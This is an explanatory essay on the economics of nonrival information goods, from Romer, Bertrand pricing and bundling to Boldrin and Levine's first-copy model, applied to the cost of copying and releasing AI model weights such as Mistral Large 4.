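# Nonrival information goods and why they are hard to control once produced

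## Nonrival goods, excludable goods and model weights

An information good is a good whose value lies in its content, whatever object carries it. Novels, songs, computer programs and chemical formulas are examples. An information good usually costs a lot to make once and almost nothing to copy, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. These features do not fit the usual economic reasoning about markets, which deals with goods like bread and cars. They also affect how much anyone can control an information good after making it. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so it is also an information good, and an unusually expensive one to make.

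### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it gets in the way of another's, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at the same time without leaving less for each other. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of salts, sugar and water that saves children with severe diarrhoea. A packet of the salts is rival because it treats only one child, but the recipe is nonrival because people can use it to treat every sick child in the world.

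Excludability is a separate matter. A good is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it, by law, by technology or simply by possession. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, called rivalry "a purely technological attribute", whereas excludability depends on the technology and the legal system together. Because the two properties are separate, there are four combinations:

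| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A car | A parking space at a shopping centre |
| **Nonrival** | Software with copyright or copy protection | Basic science, such as the physics behind the transistor |

The examples come from Romer's shorter 1990 paper, *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* In the parking example, the shopping centre could put a guard on every space, but the guard would cost more than the space is worth, so in practice nobody does it. Excludability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the cost of exclusion.

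Changing a good's excludability does not change its rivalry, or vice versa. When a village divides its common pasture into private fields, the law makes the pasture excludable, but the grass remains rival. A patent likewise makes an invention excludable, though the invention remains nonrival.

Nonrivalry also means that when someone steals a good, the owner can go on using it exactly as before but may lose exclusivity. Romer collected three cases from the newspapers of the time, all involving goods of great value. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had threatened to reveal how it made Lycra unless it paid them $10 million. Intel was suing a former employee over chip secrets, and another firm had used General Electric's drawings and metal formulas to make replacement turbine blades.

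Goods that are both nonrival and nonexcludable are called public goods. The modern theory of them goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 used two equations to distinguish private goods from what he called collective consumption goods. For a private good such as bread, the total X is the sum of what each person consumes: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. For a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole total: X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. The right amount to produce therefore depends on the sum of what everyone would pay for a little more, and each person has a reason to understate what they would pay. Samuelson's equations describe only rivalry. The definition of a public good adds the requirement that nobody can be excluded, which many nonrival goods do not meet.

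Technology is the main example. Firms spend money on new designs because they expect to keep at least some of the benefit, which they could not do if everyone could use the design from the first day. But they rarely keep all of it, so Romer described technology as a "nonrival, partially excludable good", neither a conventional good nor a public one.

Another way to describe a nonrival good is by what its copies cost. The first-copy cost is the fixed cost of producing an information good once. The marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as another copy of a digital file. If F is the first-copy cost and c the marginal cost, n copies cost F + cn. In Romer's turbine example, F is the millions of dollars of engineering work behind the first drawing, and c is the price of a photocopy.

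Romer accepted that no design is perfectly nonrival, since it has to be stored on something, such as paper or a disk. He thought this didn't matter as long as copying a design costs very little compared with creating it.

### What model weights are

To run a language model, software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. It then calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that the software multiplies and adds in this process. They make up most of the model's parameters, and people often use the two words interchangeably.

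Training sets a model's weights. A computer compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes weights as the numbers that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned.

Model weights are nonrival, like designs, although what they hold looks more like a skill. Romer counted human skills as rival because a person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. A trained model can also add, but its ability is stored in a file that can be copied without any further training.

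Weights are nonrival no matter who holds them, but models differ in who can get the file. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with the developer and a few chosen partners. Most people who use a closed model have hosted access, which means that they send requests to a model running on someone else's computers and receive answers, but never the weights. Companies also host open-weight models for customers who don't want to run their own machines.

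Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, went from hosted access to open weights within a month. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026, which let customers use the model without having its weights, and put the weights on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, on 29 October. Anyone can now download them, and the licence permits further training and commercial use, but a company that wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Open weights can therefore still be partially excludable by law, even when anyone can have a copy.

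### What a copy costs

Mistral (2026) gives Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for trained models, the file size is

1.05 × 10¹² × 16 = 1.68 × 10¹³ bits, or 2.1 terabytes.

Over a line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, the transfer takes 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours. Developers can also round each parameter to fewer bits, which they call quantisation. At 4 bits per parameter, the file shrinks to about 0.5 terabytes and the transfer takes about 1.2 hours.

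Real files are somewhat larger than this because compressed formats also store scaling factors and often keep some parts of the model at higher precision. *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, puts Mistral's own 8-bit version at over 1 terabyte and its 4-bit version at about 610 gigabytes. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, lists files as small as 233 gigabytes.

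| Version of Large 4 | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, by arithmetic | 2,100 GB | 4.7 hours |
| 8 bits, Unsloth's file | 1,115 GB | 2.5 hours |
| 4 bits, by arithmetic | 525 GB | 1.2 hours |
| 4 bits, Mistral's file | about 610 GB | 1.4 hours |
| "1 bit", Unsloth's file | 233 GB | 0.5 hours |

The smallest file reproduces the original model less closely. In Unsloth's own tests, its most likely next token matched the original's about 91% of the time, compared with about 98% for the company's 4-bit file.

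Suppose, for illustration, that sending data costs ten US cents a gigabyte. Sending the full 2.1 terabytes would then cost $210. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for training a frontier model in 2026. If training costs $200 million, the first copy costs roughly a million times as much as the second.

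The training figure is uncertain because it rests partly on a consultancy's estimates and describes frontier models in general, not Large 4. The upward trend in costs is better supported. The research group Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, which would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes that such sums are necessary, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a competitive model for much less. But even if a model cost only $10 million to train, the ratio would still be nearly 50,000 to one.

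A more serious limit of the comparison is that it covers the file but not its use. Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, takes computing time, which is rival. Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for any one token, roughly 5% of the total, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine needs ready access to all of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre processors.

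A smaller setup is possible, but slow. Spider's Web reports that the Hugging Face team ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The 610-gigabyte file would not fit in that memory, so this was presumably a more compressed version. At that speed, the computer produces about 1.3 million tokens a day. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so the same amount would cost less than $3 to buy from the company.

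A data centre does better because one set of processors can work on many users' requests together, up to a point. It resembles the swimming pool that Romer used to illustrate club goods, which are excludable and only partly nonrival. A few more swimmers barely affect the others until the lanes fill up. The weights have no such capacity limit, so a shortage of processors restricts how much work people can get out of a model but not how many people can have a copy.

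### Producing, holding and releasing

Discussions of control over AI models often conflate who can produce a model, who can limit it to a small group, and who can get it back after release. The cost structure of models makes these separate questions.

Producing the first copy of a model is expensive. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, and few organisations have that many to spare. But the cost falls over time. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026. A developer can therefore keep closed weights scarce for longer than it can keep the model's abilities scarce.

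Keeping a model closed takes few chips, but everyone with access to the file has to keep it from leaking. The low marginal cost doesn't help the developer do this, because anyone with a copy can make another just as cheaply, without having paid to produce the first. A developer can still release one version of a model and restrict another. Mistral made Large 4 available to everyone, but news.at reports that it offers a specialised variant only to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense.

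Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer exclude people by keeping the weights to itself, and it cannot undo the release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of open weights as irreversible for this reason. If Mistral deleted Large 4 from Hugging Face or replaced it with a better model, every copy that people had already downloaded would still work.

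## Why the price of a copied good falls towards the cost of copying

A seller who starts from someone else's copy of an information good hasn't paid the first-copy cost, and so can profit at prices too low for the original producer to recover that cost. How far the price then falls depends on how the two sellers compete. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the simplest account of this in 1883.

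### Price competition between identical copies

In Bertrand's model, two sellers offer exactly the same good, and each extra unit costs either of them the same amount, c. Each seller names a price and can supply the whole market. Buyers go to whichever seller is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. To find where prices settle, we can rule out every pair of prices that at least one seller would want to change:

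- If both charge the same price above c, either can cut its price by a cent and get all the buyers instead of half.
- If they charge different prices above c, the dearer one sells nothing and would do better by undercutting the other.
- If one charges c and the other charges more, the cheaper one makes no profit and could raise its price a little without losing anyone.
- If the cheaper price is below c, that seller loses money on every copy.

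The only pair left is the one where both charge c (give or take a cent, if prices have to be in whole cents).

Suppose a program costs $10 million to write and $0.10 to copy, and a million buyers would each pay up to $30 for it. A sole seller charges $30 and takes in $30 million. After subtracting $100,000 for copying and $10 million for writing, its profit is $19.9 million. Then a second seller gets the program and starts selling copies.

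| Prices | Original seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Original seller alone, at $30 | +$19.9 million | none |
| Both at $30 | +$4.95 million | +$14.95 million |
| Original at $30, second at $29.99 | −$10 million | +$29.89 million |
| Both at $0.10 | −$10 million | $0 |

If both sellers charged $30, they would split the market and each make a profit. But the second seller can roughly double its profit by cutting its price to $29.99. The original seller then does best by charging $29.98, and the price keeps falling towards the cost of copying.

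The original seller will cut its price below $10.10, its average cost per copy when it sells a million, because it has already spent the $10 million and can't get it back by refusing to sell. At any price above ten cents, it loses less by selling than by not selling, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches ten cents. A producer who expects this won't write the program.

In the model, the second seller also has little reason to enter, because it makes no profit either. If setting up cost even a small amount and the price collapsed at once, it would lose money. In practice, prices take time to fall, so a copier can earn something in the meantime, and some copiers don't care much about profit.

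A rival that had to write its own program would risk $10 million on the same prospect. A high first-copy cost can therefore protect a sole seller from rivals who have to pay it themselves, but it does little to stop someone who only has to copy the program.

Bertrand's assumptions are usually too strong for physical goods, because a factory can't suddenly serve every customer in the market. The economist Hal Varian notes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that nearly every physical production process has limited capacity. The assumptions fit information goods better. Companies that host the same open-weight model are in between, since they all have the same file but each answer uses computing time.

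### Romer's replication argument

Bertrand's result depends on two sellers competing for the same buyers. Romer reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a firm pays for its inputs. His argument concerns price takers, firms too small to influence the market price. Competition pushes the price they receive down to marginal cost.

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has "2 trillion megabytes", which is a slip.) To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need a second design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would make 6 million megabytes a year, so doubling every input, including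 the design work, would triple the output.

In general, let output be Y = G(A, X), where A is the nonrival input, such as the design, and X is the list of rival inputs, such as factories, workers and materials. The argument has four steps.

1. Multiplying the rival inputs by λ multiplies output by λ, because the firm can replicate its factory and reuse the design: G(A, λX) = λG(A, X).
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives X · ∂G/∂X = G(A, X). This is a case of Euler's theorem.
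3. In a market of price takers, each input earns its marginal product, which is the output that one more unit of it adds. The left-hand side of step 2 is therefore the total payment to the rival inputs, and it equals the whole output.
4. If the design is productive too, paying it its marginal product would add A · ∂G/∂A to the bill. The total would then be more than the firm produces.

Suppose a firm's output is Y = A√(KL), where A represents the design, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. If each input is paid its marginal product, each worker earns Y/(2L), so the workers together earn Y/2. By the same calculation, the machines earn the other Y/2. The marginal product of A is Y/A, so paying for the design as well would cost another Y, and the firm would owe twice what it makes.

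Jones concludes that ideas can earn something only if some other input receives less than its marginal product. This can't happen under price-taking competition. A firm that sold its drives at marginal cost would have this problem even if nobody ever copied the design without permission.

Romer considered two objections. One is that some inputs, such as land or managerial talent, are in fixed supply, so firms that own them earn more than their running costs and could spend the difference on research. Romer replied that this extra income is just the competitive price of the scarce input. Its owner could use it elsewhere and won't supply it for less, so the same money can't also pay for the idea. (The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine have since argued that the scarcity of early copies can pay for the work.)

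The fixed cost of a nonrival good matters however large the market is. In ordinary manufacturing, fixed costs stop mattering once the market is large enough, because a factory's average cost falls up to some level of output and then rises, so a large market has room for many factories of the best size. The average cost of a nonrival good keeps falling as more copies are sold. For the $10 million program, it is $10.10 at a million copies, $1.10 at ten million and $0.20 at a hundred million. It gets closer to ten cents but never reaches it, so a seller who charges ten cents always loses the full $10 million.

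A patent helps such a producer by letting it charge more than marginal cost, so better legal protection doesn't make it a price taker. Romer made this point about Intel, which couldn't survive by selling its chips at marginal cost, however good its patents were.

Earlier theories of growth avoided the problem by assuming that buyers didn't have to pay for ideas. In Robert Solow's model, technology arrives from outside the economy and nobody gets paid for it, while in Karl Shell's the government pays. Kenneth Arrow treated knowledge as a by-product of making other things. Romer wanted to explain why private firms choose to pay for research, so he gave them market power. In his model, each firm sells its product above marginal cost, and new firms keep entering until the extra income just covers the cost of a design.

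### The conflict between use and incentive

A price above marginal cost pays the producer, but it also keeps out people who could have used the good at almost no cost to anyone. To see this in the program example, where every buyer is willing to pay $30, suppose another million people would each pay only $5.

| Single price | Users | Producer's profit | Total benefit after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
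| $30 | 1 million | +$19.9 million | $19.9 million |
| $5 | 2 million | −$0.2 million | $24.8 million |
| $0.10 | 2 million | −$10 million | $24.8 million |

At $30, the second million people don't buy the program. Each of them would have gained $5 from a copy that costs ten cents to make, so society loses $4.9 million. At ten cents, everyone gets the program, but the producer loses the whole cost of writing it. No single price in this example serves everyone and covers the costs, because even at $5, the highest price the second group will pay, revenue is $10 million and costs are $10.2 million.

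In a 1996 draft of *Bundling Information Goods*, Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson concluded that when copies cost almost nothing, any single positive price is likely to be inefficient. They added that a price of zero would bring in no revenue to pay for development or reward innovation.

Timing makes the conflict worse. The prospect of charging $30 motivates someone to write the program, but once it exists, cutting the price to ten cents would let another million people use it without undoing any of the work. So there is always a case for making existing information goods cheaper, and if producers expect prices to be cut, they will make fewer new ones.

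A government could avoid the conflict by paying the $10 million out of taxes and letting everyone have the program at the cost of copying. It would then have to decide which programs were worth writing, without market prices to show how much people valued them.

### Telephone directories on CD-ROM

Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian applied this reasoning to the markets of the early internet in *Information Rules* (1998). One example is the telephone directory on CD-ROM. According to *Pricing Information* (1998), the lecture slides for the book's chapter on prices, the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 a disk for its New York directory in 1986. Two other firms, ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance, later entered the market, employing Chinese workers at $3.50 a day. Prices started at about $200 a disk, and competition, which the slides label "Bertrand competition", then forced them down towards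 marginal cost.

These firms didn't copy Nynex's disk. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling its database, so it too had a large first-copy cost. But nobody owned the listings, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in the 1991 *Feist* case that copyright doesn't cover facts of this kind. In the product's user guide, ProCD's president credited the ruling with making the company possible.

Matthew Zeidenberg, a graduate student in Wisconsin, then did to ProCD what the second seller does in the example. He had bought ProCD's product, which sold to the public for about $150, and read the president's letter. He told the law professor William Whitford, for *ProCD v. Zeidenberg in Context* (2004), that he combined ProCD's listings with those from a competing product and put the numbers for California and Wisconsin on the web in about May 1995. The site soon had around 20,000 hits a day. Users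 paid nothing, and Zeidenberg hoped to live off advertising, though he also told Whitford that "it wasn't all about money". A court stopped him that September, before he had put up any advertisements.

In the 1990s, Nynex also announced a website that would give users free access to 16.5 million business listings from across the United States. Advertisers paid for the site, with charges ranging from $100 for a short profile to about $3,000 for four pages of display advertising.

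The directories are good evidence that the price fell but weaker evidence of where it ended up. The products covered different places and kinds of phone number, and computers with CD-ROM drives became much more common after 1986, so part of the fall from $10,000 probably came from selling to ordinary households instead of a few large organisations. The slides don't include a final price. ProCD's $150 was still far above the cost of pressing a disk. At the end of 1994, a smaller directory of toll-free numbers sold on CD-ROM for $25 to $40, according to *AT&T's 800 Directory on the Internet* (1994).

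Encyclopaedias became much cheaper over the same period, even though the competing products were quite different. A printed set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $1,600. In 1992, according to the pricing chapter of *Information Rules*, Microsoft bought the rights to Funk & Wagnalls, a lesser encyclopaedia by then sold only in supermarkets, and turned it into Encarta, a CD priced at $49.95. *Pricing Information* reports that Britannica's sales fell by 83% between 1990 and 1996. Britannica first offered an online subscription at $2,000 a year and later one at $120, and by 1996 its own CD cost between $70 and $125. Its reputation let it charge more than Microsoft, but it still had to charge far less than before.

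### What keeps prices above the cost of copying

Most software sells for more than it costs to copy. Varian thought that sellers in industries with this cost structure would typically charge more than marginal cost, because they can usually avoid at least one of the conditions Bertrand assumed.

If two products differ, a small price cut no longer wins over every buyer. *Pricing Information* gives the example of BigBook, a directory that added maps to its listings. Jones and Mendelson (2011) found that when information goods differ in quality, the leading firm behaves almost like a monopoly, even when anyone is free to enter the market. But a difference helps the seller only as long as rivals can't copy it.

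A producer can also sell several versions of the same good at different prices. Shapiro and Varian advised sellers to set prices by what the good is worth to each buyer, because adding 10 or 20% to a unit cost of zero makes no sense. Publishers do this by selling the hardback first and the paperback months later. One website of the period charged $8.95 a month for portfolio analysis using share prices that were 20 minutes old, and another charged $50 for current ones.

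The difficulty is that people who would pay the high price may buy the cheap version instead. In the program example, suppose the producer adds a basic version, which the second million people still value at $5, and sells it to them for $5. If the first million value it at v dollars, with v above 5, they would gain v − 5 by buying it. To keep them on the full version, the producer has to leave them the same gain there, so it can charge at most

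30 − (v − 5) = 35 − v dollars.

The two versions then bring in 40 − v million dollars, which after copying costs is more than the full version alone would earn at $30, as long as v is below $9.90. The producer therefore has to make the basic version unattractive to people who would pay for the full one. Varian notes that lowering its quality can be worthwhile even when doing so costs money, so the worse version may be more expensive to make. The lower quality is a waste, but more people get to use the program, and he thought that in many cases the benefit of wider use was larger.

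Versioning doesn't always pay, and in Jones and Mendelson's analysis a monopolist offers only one product. In the example, if everyone values the basic version at half the full one, it is worth $15 to the first group and $2.50 to the second. Selling it at $2.50 would force the price of the full version down to $17.50, and total revenue would fall from $30 million to $20 million. Versioning works when the groups value features differently. For example, a 20-minute delay matters more to a stock trader than to a casual investor.

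Bundling, or selling several goods together for one price, can bring in more than selling them separately. Varian gives the example of two customers, Mark and Noah. Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, while Noah would pay $100 for the word processor and $120 for the spreadsheet. If the seller prices the programs separately, it earns most by charging $100 for each, which brings in $400. But both customers value the pair at $220, so selling the bundle at that price brings in $440.

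With a large bundle, customers don't need to have opposite tastes. Bakos and Brynjolfsson relied on the law of large numbers in the 1999 version of *Bundling Information Goods*. One person may love the horoscopes and ignore the sports scores, and another may do the reverse, but over hundreds of items these differences mostly cancel out. It is therefore much easier to predict what people would pay for the whole bundle than for any one item.

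Suppose there are 100 items, copying is free, and each person's value for each item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, independently of the others. If the items are sold separately, the most profitable price is $0.50 each. Half the people buy each item, so the seller earns an average of $25 per person. The whole bundle is worth $50 on average, with a standard deviation of only about $2.90. At a price of $45, about 96% of people buy it, and the seller earns about $43 per person. Because almost everyone buys the bundle, bundling also removes most of the waste caused by a single high price, but the seller gets nearly all the benefit. Bakos and Brynjolfsson proved that, under their assumptions, both the waste and the buyers' gain per item shrink to zero as the bundle grows.

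Bundling depends on cheap copying, because the seller supplies every buyer with many items they don't want. If the values people place on each item are spread evenly from $0 to $1, a very large bundle stops being worthwhile once each item costs about $0.41 to supply. If 99% of people have no use for any given item, the limit falls to about $0.004. Small bundles can also do worse than separate sales. If 90% of people value each of two goods at $10 and the rest value it at $1, selling each good separately at $10 reaches 90% of people, but a $20 bundle reaches only the 81% who value both at $10.

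Bundling also makes it harder for rivals to compete. A firm that sells only a spreadsheet has little to offer people who already got one with their word processor. Varian reports that when Sun brought out StarOffice to compete with Microsoft Office, it had to offer a whole suite and priced it at zero. *Bundling and competition on the Internet* (2000) extends the bundling model to competition and finds that bundles of goods that cost very little to copy can have an advantage even without the usual economies of scale. Bundling doesn't protect a seller from someone who can copy the entire bundle, which Bakos and Brynjolfsson assume the seller can prevent.

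Switching costs are the time and money people lose when they move from a program they have learned, and whose format holds their work, to another. Varian cites a study of the large systems companies use to run their operations, such as SAP's, which found that installation cost eleven times the price of the software. If moving to a rival's program costs a user $12 in time and trouble, and the rival charges $0.10, the original seller can keep that user at any price up to $12.10. At that price, a million such users would cover the $10 million first-copy cost.

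New customers have no switching costs yet, so sellers compete hard for them and may give away much of the later profit in advance. Varian compares this to ink-jet printers, which are cheap because the cartridges are expensive. An exact copy of the program opens the same files and has the same commands, so a user who moves to it has almost nothing to relearn. Switching costs therefore protect a producer much better from rival programs than from copies of its own.

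## How producers are paid when copies cannot be stopped

In Bertrand's model, the rival already has a copy and can supply the whole market. Michele Boldrin and David Levine started earlier in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002), when a single copy exists and its creator hasn't sold it yet. They argued that this copy can fetch a high price without a patent or copyright, because its buyer can make and sell more. The creator would have the right to sell the first copy, like any other property, but buyers could then copy and resell it as they liked.

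### The price of the first copy

Romer thought the cost of copying a design was small enough to ignore. Boldrin and Levine replied that nobody can use an idea until it is in a book, on a disk or in someone's memory, and that making another book or disk takes time. Until more copies are made, the existing ones are scarce and have a price above zero, even when no seller can influence that price.

Boldrin and Levine (2005) gave the model its simplest form in a later version of the paper. The creator spends C and has one copy in period 0. Each copy turns into β copies by the next period, while its owner goes on using it, so after t periods there are βᵗ copies. Let p(k) be the price of using a copy for one period when k copies exist, and let δ be today's value of a dollar received next period. The first copy then sells for

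q₀ = p(1) + δβ·p(β) + δ²β²·p(β²) + …

Each term is one period's income from all the copies in existence, discounted to today. Competing buyers will bid up to this total because the buyer of the first copy also owns every copy that descends from it. The creator goes ahead if q₀ is at least C.

Suppose 100 people want a song. The most eager would pay $99 for a month's use, the next $98, and so on down to $0, so with k copies the price of a month's use settles at 100 − k dollars. The number of copies quadruples every month, and a dollar received next month is worth 90 cents today.

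| Month | Copies | Price of a month's use | Income that month | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $99 | $99 | $99 |
| 1 | 4 | $96 | $384 | $346 |
| 2 | 16 | $84 | $1,344 | $1,089 |
| 3 | 64 | $36 | $2,304 | $1,680 |
| 4 | 256 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first copy is worth about $3,210, which is enough for a songwriter whose costs are $3,000 but not for one whose costs are $5,000. But the song is worth about $37,000 to its users, discounted in the same way, because everyone can use it for nothing from month 4 onwards. Many songs worth writing would therefore go unwritten. Boldrin and Levine accepted that competition would leave some worthwhile works unmade, but they doubted that this was a large problem in practice, and thought that monopoly rights also hold back later inventions that build on earlier ones.

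### What faster copying does to that price

Faster copying gives the owner more copies to sell early on, but it also brings the price down sooner. In the song example, the first effect wins when copying is slow and the second when it is fast:

| Copies that each copy becomes in a month | Value of the first copy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | $990 |
| 2 | $4,510 |
| 4 | $3,210 |
| 10 | $910 |
| 100 | $100 |

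How copying affects the value of the first copy depends on whether demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1%. If demand stays elastic however low the price goes, total income keeps growing as copies multiply, so faster copying makes the first copy more valuable. Boldrin and Levine pointed out that a large number of sales at a low price can still bring in a large income.

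Reason's *Creation Myths* (2003) reports the economist Benjamin Klein's reply that if demand for music were always elastic, record companies would earn more by pricing CDs as low as possible, but they don't price them that way. Boldrin and Levine answered that copying isn't quite free and that producers have limited capacity. That is a fair answer for printed books but a weaker one for files. A sole seller with almost no copying costs would keep cutting its price as long as demand was elastic, so competition would push the price further down, into the range where income falls.

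The first copy might also keep its value because it is the only one that exists this month, however many appear next month. In the example, having the only copy for a month is worth $99. If copying takes an hour instead of a month, the buyer has the only copy for just an hour, which at the same rate is worth about 14 cents. Boldrin and Levine conceded in 2005 that this part of the income vanishes as copying time shrinks.

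Danny Quah of the London School of Economics had already raised the problem. His *24/7 competitive innovation* (2002) found that letting people act faster and faster as technology improves restores the traditional view that competitive markets fail. *Digital goods and the New Economy* (reposted 2023) explains that Boldrin and Levine's result can survive very fast copying if people trade only at set intervals, because the first copy is still scarce when the market opens. When people can trade continuously, there is no such interval. But when Quah also let consumers make and sell copies, and distinguished nonrival goods from goods that anyone can reproduce without limit, he found that competitive markets were efficient.

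Another difficulty is Romer's point that a second factory doesn't need a second design. In the model, 64 copies produce new ones 64 times as fast as a single copy, but a factory that already has one master recording gains nothing from a second. Pollock's notes on the theory, *Boldrin and Levine* (2005), conclude that once a rival has its first copy, competition lowers the price to the ordinary cost of production and nobody will pay for the idea itself. Pollock thought the only part of the argument that survived was the delay before the rival gets that copy.

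The model also assumes that people who make copies get paid for them. Liebowitz noted in *Economists' Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy* (2005) that this might hold if everyone sold their copies in one giant eBay auction. On a file-sharing network, though, people download from strangers without paying them, so those strangers have no reason to pay more for the original.

Boldrin and Levine did consider copies that escape their owners. If each copy becomes β copies but the owner gets only β₀ of them, the value of the first copy is

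q₀ = p(1) + δβ₀·p(β) + δ²β₀²·p(β²) + …

The price still depends on the total number of copies, but the creator earns money only from the copies he still controls. In the song example, where one copy becomes four, the price of the first copy falls from $3,210 to about $750 if its owner keeps two of the four, and to $280 if he keeps only the one he started with.

For digital files, the evidence favours the critics. People can copy a song in seconds and a large model's weights in hours, they can trade copies at any time, and most of those who pass on a file earn nothing from it. Boldrin and Levine report that *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* was on the internet within hours of its publication in print. They make a better point when they argue that C, the cost of creating a work, can fall as well as q₀. They cite an estimate that the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 in 1992 to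 $1,000 in 2002. A musician with costs that low can manage on a small income, but the cost of training a frontier AI model has been rising.

### Charging more to buyers who make copies

Copying can also raise what people will pay for an original. A CD is worth more to someone who can copy it for the car, so the seller may be able to charge more for it. Stan Liebowitz called this indirect appropriability. Appropriability is the extent to which a producer can turn the value others get from a good into income, and here it is indirect because the producer collects the value of the copies through the price of the originals.

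Liebowitz (1985) argued in *Copying and Indirect Appropriability*, using the case of academic journals, that unauthorised copying need not harm publishers and may even benefit them. Surveys in the 1970s had found that people photocopied journals more than any other copyrighted material, mostly in libraries. Publishers began charging libraries more than individual subscribers soon after library photocopiers became popular, and the gap was widest for the journals that people copied most. Libraries also spent more on journals relative to books, and publishers launched many new titles.

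A library serves many readers even if none of them makes copies, so the higher price alone proves little. The timing and the pattern across journals are better evidence. However, according to the legal site Digital Law Online, most libraries in one survey said photocopying had not affected their subscriptions, though the net effect across the survey seemed clearly negative. By contrast, subscriptions at 53 academic libraries in Minnesota grew by about 25% between 1970/71 and 1976/77, after the state set up an interlibrary lending network.

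Producers can be paid indirectly for copies only if some of the copies' value reaches the buyer of the original. Besen and Kirby (1989) found in *Private Copying, Appropriability, and Optimal Copying Royalties* that the effects of private copying depend largely on whether this happens. A library roughly meets the condition because its budget reflects what its readers want.

The seller also has to be able to charge for that value. Suppose a CD is worth $15 to each buyer, and each buyer makes one copy worth another $3 to them. The seller can charge $18. If instead one buyer in ten makes ten such copies and the others make none, the average value is still $18, but the CD is worth $45 to the copiers and $15 to everyone else. At a single price, the seller does best by charging $15, which brings in nothing for the copies. It can recover their value only by charging the copiers more, as the journal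 publishers did with libraries.

File-sharing meets neither condition. The person who uploads a file gets nothing for it, and the seller can't tell which buyer's copy will end up with thousands of strangers. Liebowitz complained in 2005 that economists had applied his argument far beyond the cases where he had checked that its conditions held.

### Selling before the copies arrive

Lead time is the period when a producer can sell a new good before anyone else has copies ready. In the nineteenth century, American law gave English authors no copyright, but American publishers paid them for early copies of their books to print before their rivals did. Boldrin and Levine quote evidence given to a British commission in 1876–8 that some English authors earned more from these deals than from royalties at home. Competition still kept American prices low. Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* sold for six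 cents in the United States and about $2.50 in England.

Boldrin and Levine give the example of the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had no copyright because the US government produced it. The publisher W. W. Norton got the text early and had a $10 paperback in shops on 22 July 2004, the day the government put the report online for free. St. Martin's released a rival edition about two weeks later, by which time Norton had probably sold about 800,000 of its eventual 1.1 million copies. Other publishers estimated Norton's profit at about a dollar a copy, although people also downloaded the report 6.9 million times.

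Norton's profit shows that a printer can make money from a short head start. It is weaker evidence that an author can, since taxpayers had already paid for the investigation and the writing. Norton was also selling a printed book, which many people still preferred to a file.

Some goods take years to copy. India stopped recognising patents on drugs as products in 1972, but generic versions took about five years to reach the Indian market after a drug's launch elsewhere. Manufacturers usually waited a year to see whether the drug sold well, then took another three or four years to copy it and get it approved. Boldrin and Levine calculated that a drug company with five years alone on the market instead of ten would lose about 25% of the present value of its income. Their calculation contains mistakes, and at the 6% interest rate they used, the loss is nearer 13%. They also assumed the company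 would keep half the market at its old price after generics arrived. If it instead earned nothing from then on, it would lose about 43%.

Regulators may have caused much of the Indian delay, so it doesn't show that drugs are hard to copy. According to Reason, Romer thought a generic manufacturer could buy one pill, analyse it and start producing copies, which would make the right to sell the first pill "an empty promise". Producers can profit from lead time when copiers need a long time to get ready or customers will pay a lot not to wait. Lead time is worth little for a file that anyone can download and pass on the same day, unless something else slows copiers down.

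### Selling something scarce alongside the copies

A producer can also give the copies away and earn money from a complement, a good that people value more when they have a copy. Radio and television stations did this for decades by broadcasting programmes for free and selling advertising. In Boldrin and Levine's model, faster copying always raises the income from a complement, because more people have the good it complements.

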